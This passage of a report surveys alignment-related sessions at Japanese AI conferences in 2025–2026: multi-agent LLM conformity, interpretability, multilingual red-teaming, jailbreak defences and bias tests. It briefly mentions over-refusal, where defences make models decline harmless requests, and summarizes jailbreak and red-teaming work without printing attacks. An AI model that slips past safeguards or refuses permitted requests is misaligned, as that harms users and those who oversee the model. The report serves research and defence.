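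A group in which everyone follows nearly the same generous strategy may do well until someone arrives who exploits it, while a more varied group might already include a strategy that counters the exploiter, so Claude's result is not necessarily the safer one. The finding also comes from particular versions of these models, which newer ones have since replaced.

Momoha Hirose of Kyoto University gave the session's last talk, with Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto and Ritsumeikan universities as co-author. Taniguchi also helped organize an Osaka session on how language and communication emerge.

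### The 2026 session and a count of the journal

Hayashi and Kotaro Sakamoto organized another session, OS-49, at JSAI2026 on 9 June 2026. Three new organizers joined them: Horibe, who had been a speaker the year before; Mizuki Oka of the Chiba Institute of Technology; and Hamada of Araya, the company that had co-hosted the 2023 alignment conference in Tokyo. Morimura, an organizer in 2025, contributed a paper on how a reasoning model explores mazes. His co-author, Yosuke Miyanishi, had helped organize OS-32, the Osaka session on interpretability. As in Osaka, the session had five papers, and no author gave ALIGN as an affiliation. It ended with a panel discussion.

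The subject had shifted towards social behaviour. One paper modelled how social norms form, and another used simulated conversations between LLMs to study how beliefs change. No title mentioned a method for training or filtering an LLM.

Horibe continued his work on groups of LLMs with a larger team, including Masto Abe of Doshisha University and RIKEN, in *Context-Dependent Parameter Modulation and Phase Transition-like Behavior in Social Learning*. The agents repeatedly chose among options with unknown rewards that changed over time, and they could learn from each other.

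Agents based on GPT-5.2 soon stopped exploring and followed the majority, so the whole group got stuck on one option. This is risky when rewards change, because the group may not discover that another option has become better. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept exploring. In mixed groups, behaviour changed abruptly at a ratio of two GPT agents to three Claude agents.

The GPT agents also behaved differently depending on which other agents were in their group. When Horibe and colleagues tried to build these shifts into a fixed description of each agent, their predictions got worse. Designers therefore have to choose the mix of models in a group with care. In the Osaka paper, Claude's strategies grew more alike, whereas here Claude was the model that kept exploring. A model's tendency to conform may thus depend on the task or the version, and one experiment is a poor guide to how it behaves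 in general.

The session also included a study of JSAI's own journal. Fumito Takahashi of Shinshu University, who is not the Takahashi who chairs ALIGN, analysed the titles of papers it published from 2001 to 2025. He reported in *AI Safety Discussions* (Takahashi) that only 14 of 1,302 titles, or 1.08 percent, contained terms related to AI safety, alignment or the ethical, legal and social implications of AI, and concluded that the subject was at a "nascent stage". He also sorted the papers into topics. Of the five growing fastest, only dialogue systems and recommender systems included any safety-related papers.

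A count of titles is a rough measure. It can miss relevant papers, such as the two in OS-34 on periodic games and donation games, which were part of a session on alignment but have no safety term in their titles. It can also include irrelevant ones, since "alignment" is also a technical term for matching up sentences in two languages. The count goes back to 2001, long before work on aligning chatbots began, and averages about 52 papers a year. If most of the 14 are recent, the current share is well above 1 percent. The count also covers only the journal, so it leaves out conference papers, where a new subject would probably appear first.

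## The 2025 Osaka sessions on model internals and language-model safety

The conference held two more organized sessions related to alignment in Osaka on 29 May 2025, two days after OS-34. OS-42, on the safety of LLMs, took up most of the afternoon. OS-32, on interpretability, began twenty minutes after OS-42 ended, so participants could attend both.

### OS-32, on the internal workings of models

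ALIGN members co-wrote two of the five papers at OS-32, so ALIGN was more involved in the research there than at OS-34. Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo organized the session with Gouki Minegishi of the same university, Yosuke Miyanishi of CyberAgent and the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Yu Takagi of the National Institute of Informatics (NII). Every paper except the last had at least one organizer as an author.

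The Japanese programme uses the English title "Mechanistic Interpretability". Koshiro Aoki of Waseda University explained the term in the opening talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability* (青木, 高槻 and 峰岸, 2025), which he wrote with Takatsuki and Minegishi. They compared the field to reverse engineering a computer program. When a model completes "The capital of Japan is" with "Tokyo", researchers can read every number inside it, just as they can read the ones and zeros of a compiled program, but they lack a description of the algorithm, such as "look up the country in a table of capitals". Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that description.

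Mechanistic interpretability works from the bottom up and looks for causes. Aoki and colleagues distinguished it from two other approaches. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction, but treat the model as a black box. Concept-based methods look inside the model for an idea the researcher chose beforehand, without establishing how the model uses it. The boundary is partly cultural, because researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use the other methods, often discuss their work in terms of alignment, and tend to publish on blogs.

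Observation alone can mislead researchers about what a neuron detects. One of the talk's examples was a neuron in a vision network that responds to baseballs, or possibly to stripes. Photographs of baseballs may not settle the question, because the stitching looks like stripes. Researchers can instead generate an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible and examine it. They can also intervene in the model. *Introducing Extrinsic Causality for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Miyanishi, 2025), a poster from the same afternoon, described how researchers typically switch off components to find the "circuit", or group of connected parts, that represents a concept.

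Interventions can also mislead, because when researchers disable one component, another sometimes takes over its function. Aoki and colleagues discussed this as the "Hydra effect". A component may therefore matter even if removing it changes nothing. They also warned that the concepts inside more capable models may diverge from human ones, in which case there might be no simple description to recover.

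The safety applications they listed included finding and deleting sensitive information, detecting possible misalignment, and tracking new abilities as they form in training. In June 2026, Takatsuki (2026) announced in *共著サーベイが人工知能学会40周年記念論文賞 最優秀論文賞を受賞しました!* that a co-written Japanese survey of mechanistic interpretability had won the best-paper prize in JSAI's fortieth-anniversary awards.

### How a model learns to infer a task

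Minegishi's own paper was about how in-context learning develops during training. In-context learning is an LLM's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Earlier work linked this ability to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If the prompt is "Japan: Tokyo, France: Paris, Japan:", an induction head can supply "Tokyo".

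To complete "Japan: Tokyo, France: Paris, Italy:" with "Rome", a model has to infer that the task is to name capitals, then apply it to a new country. It cannot copy the answer, because "Rome" does not appear in the prompt. In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer, the type of network used in most LLMs, acquires this ability. They extended the copying task from earlier research so that the model had to infer what to do from examples, and analysed how its circuits changed during training.

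Induction heads emerge in a single abrupt transition. In the new setting, the researchers found several phases, with a different circuit in each.

This matters for anyone who monitors a model by its test scores, because different mechanisms can produce the same score. Suppose a model is trained equally often to name a country's capital, its language and its currency. If it ignored the examples and always named the capital, it would be right a third of the time. Its score would look like partial understanding, although it had not begun to infer the task. Examining the circuit could show which mechanism produced the score.

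It is less certain that LLMs develop in the same way. A controlled task makes circuits easier to trace, but an LLM learns a vast number of tasks at once. Minegishi and colleagues related the circuits they found to several phenomena seen in LLMs, but finding the same sequence of circuits in an LLM would be stronger evidence.

### An optical illusion in a neural network

*Towards Reverse-engineering the Kanizsa Illusion* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) applied mechanistic interpretability to vision. In the best-known version of the illusion, three black discs, each with a wedge missing, mark the corners of a triangle. People see the triangle's edges even where none are drawn.

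Researchers have associated such edges with predictive processing, the family of theories that includes predictive coding. In many versions, higher brain areas send predictions back to lower ones. A network without such feedback should therefore be unlikely to show the illusion.

Takatsuki and colleagues nevertheless observed it in Vision Transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information through their layers in only one direction. To find out how it arises, they developed a method that uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to track how the network's predictions change from layer to layer.

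The result is evidence that illusory edges do not require feedback, but the brain may still use feedback to produce them. The contrast between one-way networks and feedback may also be smaller than it seems, because later layers in a deep one-way network can revise what earlier ones computed, which resembles a few rounds of feedback.

Three of the four authors, Takatsuki, Ippei Fujisawa and Ryota Kanai, listed both ALIGN and Araya as affiliations. The paper is closer to Araya's neuroscience work than to AI safety, and the researchers hoped their method would help explain illusions in living brains. The method is relevant to alignment if researchers can adapt it to models whose predictions have more serious consequences.

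### What changes with the language

According to the abstracts published by JSAI, the other two papers compared models' internals across languages. Hiroto Otake and colleagues examined how models trained on different languages represent places. Earlier studies had used a few models trained mostly on English. Otake's team found signs that a model's internal representation of world geography may depend strongly on its training language.

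In *スパースオートエンコーダを用いた多言語大規模言語モデルにおけるジェンダーバイアスの調査* (2025), Tota Abe, Namgi Han and Yusuke Miyao of the University of Tokyo examined whether a multilingual LLM has one representation of gender bias or a separate one for each language.

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than its internal state has dimensions. For example, a model can represent three features in a state of only two numbers by giving them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, the state is (1, 0). If all three are equally present, they add up to (0, 0), which is the same state as when none are present. Superposition works as long as few features are present at once, and features interfere much less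 when the state has thousands of dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack the state. It learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, then describes each state h as a sum of a few of them, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on that cannot be negative. In a standard version, training tries to minimize

‖h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

The first part is the error in reproducing h. The second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by the constant λ. In the example, strengths of 1, 0 and 0 reproduce the state (1, 0) exactly, and strengths of 2, 1 and 1 do too. The penalty is λ for the first description and 4λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

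Abe, Han and Miyao gave multilingual LLMs text that fitted gender stereotypes and text that went against them. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded differently to the two, and compared the results for English and Japanese. The bias appeared in different parts of the models for each language.

If that is right, a developer who removes the features behind gender bias in English may leave the Japanese bias in place. But a feature that responds to stereotypes may not cause biased answers, since the model might use it to recognize a stereotype and avoid it. Switching the feature off and observing the answers would be a stronger test.

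### OS-42, on the safety of large language models

The full title of OS-42, in translation, was "Safety measures for large language models: with great power comes great responsibility". It had eight papers and an invited lecture. JSAI lists nine organizers:

- Masahiro Kaneko and Ayana Niwa of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi
- Takeshi Kojima of the University of Tokyo
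- Masaru Isonuma of the universities of Edinburgh and Tokyo
- Daisuke Oba of ELYZA, a Japanese AI company, and the Institute of Science Tokyo
- Akiko Murakami of Japan AISI
- Satoshi Sekine of NII
- Masao Utiyama of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology
- Danushka Bollegala of the University of Liverpool and Amazon

Their listed affiliations do not include ALIGN. Japan AISI, which the government had opened the year before, took part directly in the session through Murakami.

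Several papers dealt with harms that depend on a country's language and culture. In Japan, for example, some people judge character by blood type, so a remark about someone's blood type can be an insult that a safety test written in English would miss.

Singapore's government organized an international red-teaming exercise to find such gaps. In red teaming, testers try to draw harmful answers from a model so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Sekine led the Japanese delegation, according to Tokyo College's *Towards Building Multicultural and Multilingual Safe Large Language Models*, a report on an online debriefing in November 2024. Japan AISI and NII's centre for LLM research supported the debriefing.

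Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo drew lessons from the exercise in *Towards a Safe Large-Scale Multilingual and Multicultural Language Model* (Ema, 2025). She argued that people have to identify risks and harmful content for each region and culture, and keep updating the results. This requires people from many fields, because an engineer may not recognize an insult that a historian or a social worker would notice. Her paper discussed the difficulties of cooperating across countries and disciplines, and did not report scores for the models.

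Her argument implies work that grows with every language and never ends, since slang and prejudices change. It also leaves open who should decide what counts as harmful when people within one culture disagree.

Teresa Tsukiji, who had presented Japan's part in the exercise at the debriefing, was the first author of another paper in the session (Tsukiji, Kashiwada and colleagues, 2025). Tsukiji's co-authors included Murakami and Takayuki Semitsu of Japan AISI, Sekine, and researchers from the University of Tokyo and the company SherLOCK. Semitsu gave the talk. Murakami, Semitsu and Sekine also wrote the paper before it, with Kazuhiro Taga. JSAI published both papers without an English abstract. Japan AISI does not carry out research and development itself, but the author lists show that its staff were writing conference papers with people who do.

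Asei Ito and Kota Takaguchi presented a case in which a safety measure in one country can be a defect in another. According to their abstract in the JSAI proceedings, China requires its LLMs to "adhere to the core socialist values". Ito and Takaguchi put benchmark questions written by a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University to Chinese models, to versions that developers had adapted for Japan, and to Western models. They found evidence of censorship in the Chinese models and in the adapted versions. A Japanese company that builds on a Chinese model may therefore inherit political restrictions it did not choose, and Ito and Takaguchi advised users to check such models thoroughly.

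### Defences and fairness

Other speakers in OS-42 proposed ways to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Yuki Wakai, Kunihiro Ito and Hisashi Kashima studied defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers cannot anticipate every jailbreak in training, so some add instructions or example answers to the user's input, but these additions can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Wakai and colleagues tested an alternative called "Role Specification" on Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model from 2023, and found that it defended better against jailbreaks without making the answers worse. They tested only one, fairly old model, and attackers had not yet had a chance to adapt to the defence.

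Satoru Utsunomiya and colleagues, including Isonuma, put negative examples in a model's prompt to keep it from reproducing copyrighted text. The overlap between the model's output and the original text fell significantly. Existing "unlearning" techniques need access to the model's weights, which commercial developers usually keep private. The prompt method doesn't need that access, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the protection lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

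Two papers were about fairness. Shotaro Ishihara trained Llama 3 on reading records from a Japanese news outlet to predict which article a reader would open next. The model recommended popular articles too often, apparently because it had memorized them, and removing duplicates from the training data reduced the bias. Junya Suzuki and Makoto Fukushima proposed measuring bias with tools from psychology, including an anxiety questionnaire, because models that gave more "anxious" answers had also given more biased ones. The questionnaire could help identify biased models even if they feel nothing, provided the correlation holds for new models.

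Naoaki Okazaki of the Institute of Science Tokyo closed the session with an invited lecture prepared with Kaneko, *安全な大規模言語モデルの構築と利用を目指して* (Okazaki and Kaneko, 2025). It covered building LLMs safely, including training with synthetic data, the approach CyberAgent's researchers had taken with AnswerCarefully in OS-34. It also covered using them safely, including measuring bias across languages and having a model reduce its own bias. Another topic was membership inference, or working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Membership inference can expose private information, but it could also help an author find out whether a developer used a book without permission.

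### A test of Japanese models with stereotypes

A paper from a general session the day before shows why researchers wanted better safeguards in Japanese. *ステレオタイプを含むプロンプトに対する日本語LLMの安全性の分析* (Nakanishi, Sano and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Tsukuba and the Polytechnic University of Milan, compares models trained on Japanese, English and Chinese. It uses 3,612 prompts, made by combining 301 social groups with 12 templates designed to elicit stereotypes.

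LLM-jp, an open Japanese model from a project led by NII, refused least often and was more likely than the others to give toxic, negative answers. The wording of the prompt had a large effect, and some categories of social group drew especially strong reactions.

The two main findings may be partly the same finding. Suppose two models each give toxic answers to 10 percent of the prompts they don't refuse. If one refuses half of all prompts and the other refuses 5 percent, toxic answers make up 5 percent of the first model's responses and 9.5 percent of the second's. The second looks almost twice as toxic only because it answers more often. Refusing is not always better, since a model that declines every question about a minority is of little use to members of that minority. Even so, Nakanishi and colleagues had good reason to call for better safety mechanisms, because the prompts were designed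 to draw out prejudice, and a safe model should either decline them or answer without prejudice.

### Two meanings of safety

In OS-42, as in this study, safety was mainly about what a model does to people, such as insulting them, copying their work or withholding information. Researchers can test for these harms directly, but only with prompts they think of, and they have to decide what counts as harm. In OS-32, safety depended on knowing why a model behaves as it does. This could help researchers predict its behaviour in untested situations, but they would still have to decide which behaviour is acceptable.

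Both kinds of research could help address LLM-jp's toxic answers. The model may fail to recognize some Japanese stereotypes, or it may recognize them and answer anyway. Either fault could produce the same answers, but the first calls for better examples of Japanese stereotypes and the second for training in how to respond to them. Comparing the model's internal features, as Abe, Han and Miyao did for gender bias, might help identify the fault, and new prompts would then show whether the remedy had worked.
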